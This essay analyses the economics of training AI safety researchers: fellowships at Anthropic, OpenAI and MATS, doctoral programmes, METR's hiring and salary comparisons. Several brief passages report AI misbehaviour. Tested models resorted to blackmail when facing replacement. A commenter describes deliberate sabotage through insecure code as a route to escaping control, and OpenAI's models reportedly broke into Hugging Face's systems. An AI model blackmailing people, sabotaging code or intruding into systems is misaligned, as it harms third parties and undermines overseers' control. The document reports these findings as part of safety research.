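There is still a good case for training researchers. Today's juniors are the main source of future supervisors, and some fellows start organisations that employ others. Kidd also lists several research areas that could take in many more people, such as methods for controlling AI systems and helping humans oversee them. Kairos and Constellation think additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the most talented tenth, but they don't claim that research matters less.

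Hiring more operations staff could help researchers too. *Talent Constraints* points out that a good head of operations may allow an organisation to take on several more researchers. In the formula, such a hire would increase the number of posts that an organisation can use, and a good research manager would increase k. Junior researchers now waiting for jobs could therefore be among those who gain.

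Kairos and Constellation launched the Generator Residency, a three-month programme planned for 15 to 30 people in summer 2026. By November, Larkin had listed two new programmes that came from it. One prepares technical people for policy work in Washington. The other, M3, is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, who should need less supervision than most newcomers and may soon be able to supervise others.

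## What AI developers gain and what they give up

AI developers can hire safety researchers whom charities have trained, or pay to train their own. Anthropic does both, and its spending on its own fellowship gives a rough idea of how much the charities' training is worth to a developer.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships

The Anthropic Fellows Program is full-time and lasts four months. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and works on it with a mentor, aiming to produce public work such as a paper. In 2026 Anthropic advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week in the US and about $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants must be able to program in Python, but they don't need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning. They must also have permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows.

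More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later worked full-time on AI safety at the company. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, a copy of an older version of Anthropic's page, reports that over 80% of fellows in one of the first cohorts produced papers and over 40% of the first cohort joined the company. The drop may not mean much, since recent fellows have had less time to publish.

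Anthropic has also published figures for job offers, which are separate from the figures for fellows who joined. In January 2026 it said that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer, and it has since advertised a range of 25% to 50% across cohorts. If about 45% get offers and 35% join, nearly four in five accept. These figures may cover different cohorts, but they suggest that Anthropic hires most of the fellows it wants.

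In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar programme, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, as a pilot. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so it's too early to know how many fellows OpenAI will hire. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from OpenAI, and must produce a substantial piece of research. They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) notes that applicants need no particular academic credentials but do need references.

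OpenAI gives its fellows credits to use its models but no access to its internal systems, so they can't examine unreleased models or how the company trains them. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with open-source models and publicly available services, so the two programmes may be more alike than OpenAI's restriction suggests. Withholding internal access protects company secrets, but it also means that most of what fellows learn is useful to other employers. According to Becker's theory, a company shouldn't pay for training like that unless it gets something else in return.

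Google DeepMind's researchers also mentor newcomers at MATS, where donors cover the costs. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS offered $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Anthropic's fellows receive a stipend of about $16,700 a month but have to find their own housing.

### What a hire costs

Four months is about 17.3 weeks, so at the 2026 rates:

Cost per fellow = (17.3 × $3,850) + (4 × $15,000) ≈ $127,000

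Only some fellows join the company, and dividing by their share gives the cost per hire:

| Share of fellows who join | Cost per hire |
|---|---|
| 25% | $507,000 |
| 35% | $362,000 |
| 40% | $317,000 |
| 50% | $253,000 |

The 40% row combines 2026 terms with the results of a cohort that started in 2025, so it doesn't show what Anthropic paid for those hires. The 35% row is a better guide because it covers more cohorts. The other two rows use the ends of the range for job offers and assume everyone accepts.

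These costs leave out benefits, office space and mentors' time. If a mentor spends four hours a week on each fellow and the mentor's time costs the company $250 an hour, mentoring adds about $17,000 per fellow, or $50,000 per hire at the 35% rate. The company could be giving up much more than that if the mentor would otherwise have been doing important research.

On the other hand, the company also gets the research that fellows produce, including the work of those it doesn't hire. If R is what one fellow's research is worth to Anthropic, then:

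Net cost per hire = ($127,000 − R) / share who join

At the 35% rate, the net cost falls to $220,000 if R is $50,000, and to zero if R is $127,000. R is hard to estimate, but Anthropic's pay for another group of fellows gives some indication. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports pay of $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. The science and engineering fellows are specialists with doctorates who build tests and datasets for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic says it now uses the work of a pilot group of more than 20 directly in Claude's training.

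Safety fellows get about $67,000 over the same period. They often have less experience, and they also get mentoring and a paper with their name on it, so they may be accepting some of the pay gap in exchange for training. But if their research is worth even half the lowest salary in the specialist programme, R is already $50,000.

Some of the people Anthropic hires from the programme would probably have joined anyway. If half would have joined anyway, each additional hire costs $724,000, not counting the value of the research. The company would still know more about all of them than it could have learned from interviews.

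### What the company gets besides staff

Some fellows' research has been useful to Anthropic. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method needs only a handful of examples to block a whole class of similar attacks. Anthropic describes it as a key part of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it uses for models that might help someone build weapons. If the protections work, the public is safer, and the company can sell a powerful model it might otherwise have had to hold back. Anthropic's own staff might have found the method, but perhaps not as soon.

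Watching people work for four months also helps the company avoid hiring mistakes. If 30% of people hired after interviews alone turned out badly, compared with 10% of those hired after a fellowship, and each bad hire wasted $300,000 in pay and supervisors' time, the fellowship would save $60,000 per hire. These figures are invented, but savings of roughly this size would cover only part of the $362,000. Anthropic treats the programme as a route to employment, since it looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job there.

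The benefit to Anthropic's reputation is harder to measure. In one project, fellows tested 16 models from various developers in simulated companies, giving them access to email and sensitive information. When a model faced being replaced, or had a goal that conflicted with the simulated company's, it sometimes resorted to blackmail. The finding embarrassed the whole industry, but publishing it made Anthropic look candid. A reputation for candour attracts applicants and may reassure customers and governments. The public benefits from that reputation only if Anthropic is as careful as it appears.

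### What developers give up

If each of Anthropic's 200 fellows took four hours of a mentor's time a week, the programme has used nearly 14,000 hours of mentors' time, or about seven years of full-time work. Mentors get some of that time back because the fellows work on the mentors' ideas, but the mentors have less time to supervise new employees.

Developers also give up some control over the results. Anthropic's fellows released a tool that traces some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and anyone can use it, including rival companies and students. This is probably the programme's clearest public benefit. Anthropic may lose little by sharing the tool, since customers rarely choose a model because its maker has better tools for studying it.

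Publishing research can also help people who would misuse it. Other fellows built AI agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Publishing such findings alerts the contracts' owners to the risk, but also shows thieves what is possible.

Nearly two thirds of fellows don't join Anthropic, and the company says it has helped many of them find safety work elsewhere. Any rival that hires one benefits from training that Anthropic paid for. But Anthropic has the first chance to make an offer, so many of those who leave are people it decided not to hire, and it loses less than it would if it had wanted to keep them all.

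Some former fellows may later criticise the developer that trained them or test its models for an independent evaluator, which gains from hiring people who know how the developer's researchers think. The fellowship could make these critics more skilled, but they may hesitate to criticise a mentor whose reference they still need or a company they hope to join.

### When charities pay for the training

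Kidd, who helps run MATS, has estimated that about 22% of its alumni work on safety at for-profit companies. If the $20.9 million that MATS received in 2025 were spread evenly over its fellows, training that 22% would cost about $4.6 million. The estimate is crude, partly because some of these companies are small safety start-ups rather than frontier developers.

In return, developers provide mentors. A MATS summer cohort of 120 needs at least 1,400 hours of meetings. At $250 an hour, mentors' time for three such cohorts a year would be worth about $1.1 million, or $4.3 million if mentors gave each participant four hours a week instead of one. But many mentors work for nonprofits or governments, so the developers' share is smaller. Developers probably get more from MATS than they put in, even before counting the research.

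Whether donors are subsidising AI developers depends on what the developers would do without MATS. Anthropic is willing to spend $127,000 on training and assessing one person. If it would expand its own programme to replace MATS, donors are saving a rich company money and adding few people to the field. If it would instead hire fewer people for safety, donors are paying for work that wouldn't otherwise happen. A shortage of mentors makes it harder for Anthropic to replace MATS completely.

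MATS could test this by charging companies for each fellow they hire. A fee of $100,000 would be far below the $362,000 that Anthropic spends per hire through its own fellowship. If companies paid, donors could instead fund people going to nonprofits and governments. But MATS would have a financial reason to steer fellows towards companies, which its critics already worry about.

Constellation also receives charitable funding and works with AI developers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists it with MATS among the biggest grantees of a Coefficient Giving team that gave away over $150 million in 2025. Constellation handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship, runs the fellowship's Berkeley workspace, and provides workspace for OpenAI's fellows. Even if the companies pay the full cost of these services, they benefit from a research centre that donors helped to build, where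 their fellows can meet people from across the field.

### The charge that donors recruit for developers

Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* started a long argument in November 2025. One commenter wrote that a sceptic could say MATS mainly recruits and trains people for the big AI companies. The sceptic could then ask why money for AI safety, if it is scarce, should be used to make hiring easier for "extremely well resourced companies".

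The commenter was also worried about what nonprofits choose to work on. A normal business learns from its customers whether its work is useful. An AI safety nonprofit learns this mostly from its funders, from the AI companies and from what people in the Bay Area admire. Many of the people it wants to impress work for the AI companies, so it could end up doing what those companies want without anyone telling it to.

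Kidd agreed that this was a risk. He said MATS picks some mentors for the diversity of their views, includes people who disagree with each other on its selection committee, and requires everyone to declare conflicts of interest.

But the committee has close links to the main donor, Coefficient Giving. On the podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd told host Jacob Haimes that MATS had tried to work out how the donor made decisions and had built the committee from the kind of experts it consulted. Haimes saw this as a possible warning sign. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving now trusts the process and that MATS doesn't consult it about mentors. The donor may well leave MATS alone, but it has less need to interfere if both rely on the same experts.

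Another critic doubted that safety work at developers does much good. The critic thought that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about as likely to be safe as Anthropic's models if someone made it far more intelligent than humans. This was a judgement, with no measurements to support it. If the critic is right, Anthropic's safety researchers have achieved little that will matter later. The critic also believed that people who work at these companies come under pressure to understate the risks. Kidd disagreed, and wanted more people at both companies working on safeguards for more dangerous models.

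A third commenter gave a reason why safety work at AI developers could matter. Current models often write insecure code by accident, so if a model did it deliberately, as part of a plan to escape human control, its developer might not notice. Training models to make fewer of these mistakes would make deliberate sabotage stand out, and monitoring systems could detect it more easily. Only people who can change how a company trains its models can do this for the models that people use.

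The same commenter thought better-behaved models had a drawback, because they make developers look more competent than they are and remove some of the small failures that might have alarmed the public. But the commenter also thought companies would fix the most embarrassing failures anyway, so leaving the work undone wouldn't preserve many useful warnings.

Training can also send people directly into capabilities work. One participant in the debate helped run recruiting workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, between 2018 and 2020. This participant most clearly influenced the career of someone who seemed uninterested at first, came round to working on AI safety, and a few months later left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI. Kidd replied that by his estimate only about 2% of MATS alumni do capabilities work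 at frontier developers, and that very few work at OpenAI in any role.

The figure could rise if fellows don't care much about the risks, because they would have less reason to stay in safety when a capabilities team offers them a better job. One critic claimed that half of the fellows still couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival when they finished, which Kidd disputed. Someone who had attended two rounds of MATS had met a few fellows who weren't particularly concerned about this, but thought most were very worried.

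### Weighing safety careers against capabilities careers

In a separate online discussion, MATS commented that its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by 8 to 1. If 80% of alumni work in safety, about 10% work on capabilities. That is five times Kidd's estimate, but his covered only frontier developers. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, only one of 72 respondents (1.4%) worked on capabilities. Such surveys tend to miss people who have left safety, so the 8 to 1 ratio is more believable.

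A simple test shows how much this ratio can settle. Let S be the number of people that training adds to safety work and b the average benefit of each. Let K be the number it adds to capabilities work and h the average harm of each. Training helps on balance if:

S × b > K × h

If training produces eight safety workers for every capabilities worker, it does more good than harm as long as a capabilities worker does less than eight times as much harm as a safety worker does good. MATS guessed in a comment that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, but also considered 10 plausible. On those estimates, the benefit of training is 800 or 80 times the harm.

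The usual argument for such a low value of h is that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and that 1% growth in safety does as much good as 1% growth in capabilities does harm. Expanding safety by 1% takes 10 people and expanding capabilities by 1% takes 100, so each capabilities worker does a tenth as much harm as a safety worker does good. Another commenter, using the same made-up totals, pointed out that adding 500 people to each side would improve the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10:1 to 7:1.

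That improvement doesn't guarantee a safer world. If 500 more capabilities researchers help bring dangerous systems forward by a year, and the 500 new safety researchers need two years to make those systems safe, the better ratio does little to reduce the danger. The low value of h follows only if the two kinds of growth matter equally, which critics dispute.

The test also counts only the people that training adds, while the ratio of 8 to 1 counts everyone. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 fellows ended up in safety work, but S was only 15 because the rest would have joined anyway or displaced someone. If ten of the other 20 fellows go into capabilities work, five of whom would otherwise have stayed out of it, and they displace nobody, K is 5 and the ratio is 3 to 1. Developers can choose from a large pool of engineers, so they would probably have filled most of the capabilities jobs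 without these fellows, and K could be close to zero. It could even be negative if MATS persuades enough people to leave capabilities work.

Critics also disagree about which jobs belong in S. If 22 of the 80 people in safety work for companies, moving all of them to the other side changes 80 to 10 into 58 to 32, or 1.8 to 1. Counting them separately allows for views in between. Let each safety worker outside the companies do one unit of good, let d be the value of a safety worker at a company, and let h be the harm done by a capabilities worker. For 100 fellows:

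Net benefit = 58 + 22d − 10h

| View of company safety work | d | h | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As useful as safety work elsewhere | 1 | 0.1 | 79 |
| Worthless | 0 | 1 | 48 |
| As harmful as capabilities work | −1 | 1 | 26 |
| As harmful as capabilities work, which does twice the harm | −2 | 2 | −6 |

So a sceptic can think that safety work at companies is useless and still support MATS. To conclude that MATS does harm overall, they would have to believe that someone at a company does nearly twice as much harm as someone elsewhere does good. Some critics also think that most safety research outside the companies is nearly worthless, which makes that conclusion much easier to reach. These figures are again totals rather than counts of the people MATS added to the field, so they don't show whether donors get good value.

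Anthropic's fellowship shows how hard it can be to classify a job. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in safety, security, and economics and policy for the cohort that starts in January 2027. It also lists tracks in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model learns from rewards, and in machine learning systems and performance.

RL fellows may build environments, which are practice tasks for a model, to improve Claude's capabilities, and they may also build them for safety-related tasks. In the debate over Kidd's essay, one commenter thought that safety-related environments were useful on balance. A critic expected most of them to resemble an exercise in navigating Wikipedia, which someone could present as reducing false statements but which would mainly make the model more useful. Two fellows with the same job title could therefore build similar software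 with different effects, one mostly making Claude safer and the other mostly making it more powerful.

Constellation supports the Anthropic fellows who work on safety and security, while Anthropic itself supports those on capabilities projects. But when Anthropic advertised the RL track, everyone applied through the same Constellation form and was considered for every track by default. Someone who applied because of the programme's reputation for safety could have received an offer to work on capabilities. Anthropic planned to separate the applications in future rounds.

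The largest disagreement is over how far back to count the safety movement's effects. One critic of Kidd's essay argued that the most important founders to come out of AI safety are those who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. If the movement caused these companies to exist, their capabilities work could outweigh everything that MATS alumni have done. Kidd preferred to count organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo. He knew of about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, but only two start-ups from the safety community that sell training environments or data to developers.

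In the other discussion, a defender of training programmes replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it with making people take the risks seriously. Without the movement, the world might have built the same systems a little later and been less prepared for them. The defender also argued that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that new training programmes can do little to speed it up. That is a good reason to expect the next fellowship to do less harm than the events that led to OpenAI, but it leaves open whether a fellow who joins a developer's safety team makes the public safer.

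## What universities gain and lose

AI developers recruit from universities as well as from fellowships. Universities train doctoral students in AI safety and employ many of the professors whom developers most want to hire. Companies, charities and governments pay for some of this training, which also brings universities publications and prestige. Universities are worse off when professors and new graduates leave for companies that pay far more.

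### How the money arrives

Mace AI, a Miami company that looks for weaknesses in other companies' AI agents, is funding one doctoral student at the University of Virginia for 2026–27. The gift is renewable, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026), which doesn't give the amount. The student will work on AI safety and on explaining how AI systems reach their decisions, so the company gets research close to its own business without employing the researcher. If Mace AI doesn't renew the gift, the university will have to find money for the remaining years of the doctorate.

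Charities often support people who already have a university place. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems cooperate and come into conflict, chose 14 PhD fellows from 240 applicants for 2026. According to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), all of them get annual budgets for conferences and computing. Only those in the top 1% of applicants, which would be two or three people, also get up to $40,000 a year towards living costs, for up to three years. At least nine of the 14 were already doing doctorates, so the fellowship probably does more to change what students work on than to increase the number of students.

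Governments pay for whole centres. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, offered up to £117 million for 10 to 15 doctoral training centres in AI, each with five cohorts of students. It pays the full economic cost, including overheads such as buildings and administration. UKRI says partners, including Google and IBM, added £110 million in cash or in kind.

One of these centres, at York, trains students only in AI safety. The University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence* offers four years of tuition fees and a tax-free stipend, which for 2026–27 is £31,000 for home students and £21,000 for international students. The centre has more than thirty partners, including companies and regulators. Students spend time working in industry, and some partners expect to offer jobs to graduates, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. Those partners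 can assess students before other employers can, while taxpayers pay for much of the training.

Some of this work falls outside AI safety in the sense used here. York also trains people to make AI safer in transport and healthcare. A similar centre led by King's College London focuses on symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and models, according to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme*. Some graduates of the two centres may never work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI.

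York's higher stipend comes from a pilot scheme that pays 500 home students up to £10,000 extra a year, according to the UK government's *TechExpert*. The pilot will test whether better pay makes a doctorate competitive with a first job in industry. In return, students do up to 10 days a year of extra activities, such as promoting careers in technology, according to *TechExpert* (2025) by CDT SPADS, another centre in the scheme. At the full rate, the extra pay comes to £40,000 per student over four years. If one student in five would otherwise have taken a job, each additional doctoral student costs £200,000 in extra stipends, because the scheme also pays the four who would have enrolled anyway.

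Research grants pay for staff as well as students. UK AISI's Alignment Project had awarded grants to 60 projects in eight countries by February 2026. Its total funding is £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. One grant supports five full-time researchers for two years at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them.

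Many academics applied for funding without success. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. If each application took one person a week, the unsuccessful ones took about 15 years of work in total.

UK AISI's separate Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and asks for research that wouldn't otherwise happen. This is the right condition for a funder that wants its money to make a difference, though applicants have a reason to say they meet it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on agreed milestones. Universities therefore have to pay salaries first and claim the money back, which is easier for richer universities.

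Developers also fund research through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, including the California Institute of Technology.

Universities probably earn much more from tuition for AI as a whole. The number of American master's graduates in AI software and related fields rose by 82% between 2022 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. AI safety courses may attract some of these students, but there are no figures on how many.

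### Where graduates and professors go

Most new AI PhDs go to work for companies, but the share doing so has fallen. In the United States and Canada, 288 of the 442 new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry, academia or government in 2024 went into industry (65%), compared with 280 of 362 in 2022 (77%). The number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

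The change may not have lasted. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers computing departments in the same two countries. Among the surveyed departments that reported every year, industry's share of new American computing PhDs rose from 54.8% in 2024 to 61.4% in 2025, while academia's share fell from 40.1% to 33.1%. These figures cover all of computing, so the trend in AI may differ.

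Neither source gives separate figures for AI safety. People with safety doctorates can also work for nonprofits and government institutes, so the share going to companies could be well below 60%. But it could be higher, because developers pay very well for people who understand their models.

Few computing professors seem to leave for companies in any one year. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports 267 departures in 2025, 20 of them (7.5%) to non-academic jobs. Far more professors retired or moved to another university.

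The Atlantic found more than 80 current and former professors at four AI companies, according to *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian summary of its article. They moved over several years, and some came from physics, economics or philosophy, so the count doesn't contradict the survey. The survey may miss professors on leave, who still belong to their universities. Stanford's business school has two professors away this year, and its dean worries about losing faculty to AI companies, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

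Many of those on leave may not come back. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who have joined AI companies on leave to stay there, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. According to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a study of about 42,000 American AI researchers similarly found that about 70% of those who moved to industry were still there five years later. It also found that people under 40 were about six times as likely as older colleagues to leave a university.

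The same study compared people who left for industry with similar people who stayed in universities. The Korean journalist 이 reports in *연구실서 빅테크로… 기업에 쏠리는 AI 인재·연산자원* that those who left earned 63% more, published 65% fewer papers a year and produced more than six times as many patents. The researchers and their employers gained, but other scientists lost access to some of the researchers' work. Safety researchers may publish more than most people at AI companies, since developers often want credit for safety work, but the study doesn't measure this.

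AI safety can gain when a university loses a researcher. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the most prestigious prize in mathematics in July 2026 and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. If he would otherwise have stayed in pure mathematics, safety work gains a very able researcher. Anca Dragan, who joined Google DeepMind from Berkeley, already worked on AI safety, and wanted the data, computing power and budget to study the most advanced models. Her move adds only the work she couldn't have done at Berkeley, minus what her students there lose.

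Companies sometimes compensate a university when they hire its researchers. Google gave $600,000 to Geoffrey Hinton's research group at Toronto shortly before it announced that it was buying his start-up. When DeepMind hired seven researchers from Oxford, it gave the university research funding worth millions, and three of the seven kept joint posts as professors. But these deals are more than a decade old, and a department that loses a professor today may get nothing.

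### What students lose when professors leave

The best evidence on students comes from Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. They searched LinkedIn profiles and found 211 AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 went to companies and 62 founded their own. Gofman and Jin then counted how many graduates of 84 universities went on to found AI start-ups, and estimated:

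ln(1 + F) = u + y + β × B + φ × R + error

F is the number of founders among one year's graduates, B is the share of the university's AI professors who had left in earlier years, and R is the ranking of its computing department. u allows for lasting differences between universities, and y allows for changes that affected all of them in a given year. β therefore shows whether a university produced fewer founders than usual after losing more professors than usual.

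When departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated were one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation), the number of founders among those students was nearly 5% lower. Their start-ups also raised 20% less early funding, a drop of about $1.66 million. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, perhaps because the students had already learned from the professors who left.

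The universities' other information technology start-ups didn't suffer, so a general decline there is an unlikely explanation. Gofman and Jin also found no sign that the best doctoral students had gone elsewhere. They conclude that students probably missed out on specialised knowledge. But this wasn't an experiment, and the effect on the number of founders is small. The average university produced 0.67 AI founders a year, so a 5% drop means roughly one fewer founder every 30 years.

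Having fewer AI start-ups isn't necessarily bad for safety, since many do capabilities work. The finding matters because AI safety students also need expert teachers, who may be harder to replace in such a small field. This is an inference from AI as a whole, and nobody seems to have tested it on safety students.

Doctorates give another rough measure of the loss. The median computing programme awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor, according to the Computing Research Association. A professor who leaves for ten years would therefore supervise four or five fewer doctorates. The loss is much smaller if the university hires a replacement or the students find another supervisor. But departments filled only 31 of the 43 full professorships they tried to fill in 2025, and when any post stayed empty, the most common reason was that candidates turned down the offer.

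### A doctorate or a short fellowship

For a student, a doctorate offers years of secure funding but less money per month:

| Route | Length | Total stipend | Stipend per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| York doctorate, home student | 4 years | £124,000 | £2,600 |
| York doctorate, international student | 4 years | £84,000 | £1,750 |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | 13 weeks | £11,000 | £3,700 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000, plus housing and meals | $5,400 |

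Suppose a graduate could earn £45,000 in industry, or roughly £36,000 after tax. Ignoring raises, a four-year doctorate with a £31,000 stipend would cost her about £20,000 in lost income, and one with the standard £21,000 stipend would cost her about £60,000. A fellowship costs her little and lets her find out sooner whether she likes the work. The doctorate is worth more if she later leaves AI safety, because other employers recognise it.

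A university gains more from a doctorate than from a fellowship held elsewhere. The doctorate brings it fees, several years of research and often some teaching. The fellowship brings it nothing directly, but can help it find good students. Three of the 14 Cooperative AI fellows had been at MATS, and one of them was doing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

A doctorate gives an employer years of evidence that someone can work independently, which a three-month project often can't show. But a thesis can be very different from the work an evaluator or a policy team needs, and the employer has to wait much longer for the graduate.

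The money for one York doctoral stipend could pay for about 11 LASR fellowship stipends. With an hour of supervision a week each, the 11 fellows would need 143 hours in total, and the doctoral student would need about 180 hours over four years of 45 working weeks. The fellowships look like much better value if employers have room for more juniors. But if employers lack people who can work without guidance, one good doctoral graduate may add more than several fellows who can't find jobs.

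Public funding for doctorates is also under pressure, so private money is more likely to add places. The AAU, an association of major American research universities, says uncertainty about federal funding has led to a 15% fall in doctoral admissions at those universities. A charity that pays for a place a university has just cut is probably adding a researcher, but if it pays a student who already has full funding, it may only be raising her income.

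### Whether company money steers research

Tiku reports a worry that corporate backing can distort how researchers approach their work. Her example was economists who had joined AI companies, but the worry also applies to professors who stay in universities and take company money. If a professor's student is funded by a gift that the company can end after a year, the professor has a reason to choose topics the company likes, even if nobody there asks for them.

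Company money can also change which topics get studied, even if it doesn't influence the findings. Suppose a department can supervise ten safety students, and a company offers to fund five places for research on making AI agents more reliable. If the department has funding for only five students, the company's money adds five more. If it already has funding for ten, the company's students may replace five others, some of whom might have studied how governments should regulate that company.

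The usual reply is that universities can't study advanced AI properly without companies' help. According to 爱范儿, academic labs working without companies built about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s, but less than 10% in the 2020s. A Google spokesman also defended the company's record, saying it had given more than $250 million to academic research since 2005 and that many professors who joined the company had later returned to their universities, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute.

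The reply is strongest for research that needs very large experiments or unreleased models. It is weaker for other research, since even Anthropic's own fellows work mainly with open-source models and public services. Companies can also help without choosing the researchers. The Alignment Project pools money from OpenAI, Anthropic, governments and charities, and gives researchers grants and dedicated computing power, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Its advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist, along with several academics and the head of Redwood Research. Still, a professor with one of these grants has less reason to please any single company than one who relies on a company's yearly gift. A company that wants to fund a student directly could reduce the pressure to please it by committing the money for the whole doctorate at the start.

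## Evaluators and governments competing for the same people

Independent evaluators and governments compete with AI developers for many of the same people. METR, an evaluator in Berkeley, offers salaries close to the developers' and still can't find enough staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in summer 2026 that she would ideally make the team many times larger, and that METR could raise the money but couldn't find the people, according to JRJ's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

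On 14 August, METR, which had about 35 staff, announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. If its average salary is $400,000, 35 people cost $14 million a year, so the commitments would cover their salaries for about five years. METR also has to pay for computing and offices, but money seems easier to find than staff.

The vacancies explain part of the difficulty. METR (2026) advertised salaries of $285,548 to $503,116 for technical staff and was willing to pay exceptional researchers much more. It wanted people who had experience of advanced machine learning research and could lead large software projects. Another job, managing its cloud computing, required at least eight years' experience. Someone who has just finished a three-month fellowship is unlikely to get either job.

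METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, is more positive about hiring. It mentions "strong interest from candidates" and new researchers from top PhD programmes. METR wrote it for supporters, who want to see their money put to use, whereas a press interview is a chance to appeal for applicants. Both accounts can be true if METR steadily hires good people but could use far more of them.

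The shortage affects what METR can investigate. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated. They got two days at OpenAI, later extended to six, and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents let them cover more ground but were a poor substitute for more investigators. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

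### What developers and governments pay

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes a post on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies severe risks from its models. Segye Ilbo gives the pay for two more recent vacancies at developers. The table compares these with METR's advertisements:

| Employer | Work | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
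| METR | Technical staff | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR | Cloud infrastructure | $286,000–$429,000 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness | $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI | Reducing risks from advanced AI | $380,000–$500,000, plus shares |
| Anthropic | Alignment research | $350,000–$500,000 |

METR's highest advertised salary is slightly above the developers', but as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer. In a hypothetical case where a developer offers a $500,000 salary plus $300,000 a year in shares, METR would have to pay $800,000 to match it. METR's president, Chris Painter, has acknowledged this difference.

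The shares could eventually help METR. Many Anthropic employees will be able to sell theirs by about May 2027, and someone who has just made several million dollars may care less about their next salary. Some might then prefer to work for an evaluator or a government.

Governments pay much less. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute told applicants for technical jobs that most offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000. The top of that range is under $200,000, well below the bottom of METR's. Salaries are generally lower in London than in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a civil service pension is worth a lot, but a researcher who could work for a developer would usually still give up a good deal of money to join the institute. Governments therefore depend on people who want to influence public policy or don't want to work for a developer.

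### When changing jobs helps the public

If METR hires someone from Anthropic's safety team and Anthropic then raises salaries to keep the rest, the remaining researchers earn more, but the field has no more people than before. This is another case of the incidence problem, with donors' money ending up as higher pay.

The public can still gain, because the same person may do more good in a different job. Let E be the value to the public of her work at the evaluator and A the value of her work in her old job. R is the value of her replacement's work, minus the value of any safety work the replacement gives up:

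Public gain = E − A + R

Suppose a safety researcher moves from Anthropic, where her work is worth 8 units to the public, to METR, where it is worth 10. If Anthropic leaves her post empty, the public gains 2. If Anthropic fills it with an engineer from advertising whose safety work is worth 6, the public gains 8. But if the replacement, whose work at Anthropic is also worth 6, was doing safety work worth 7 at a nonprofit that can't replace him, then R, the net value of his move, is −1 and the public gains only 1.

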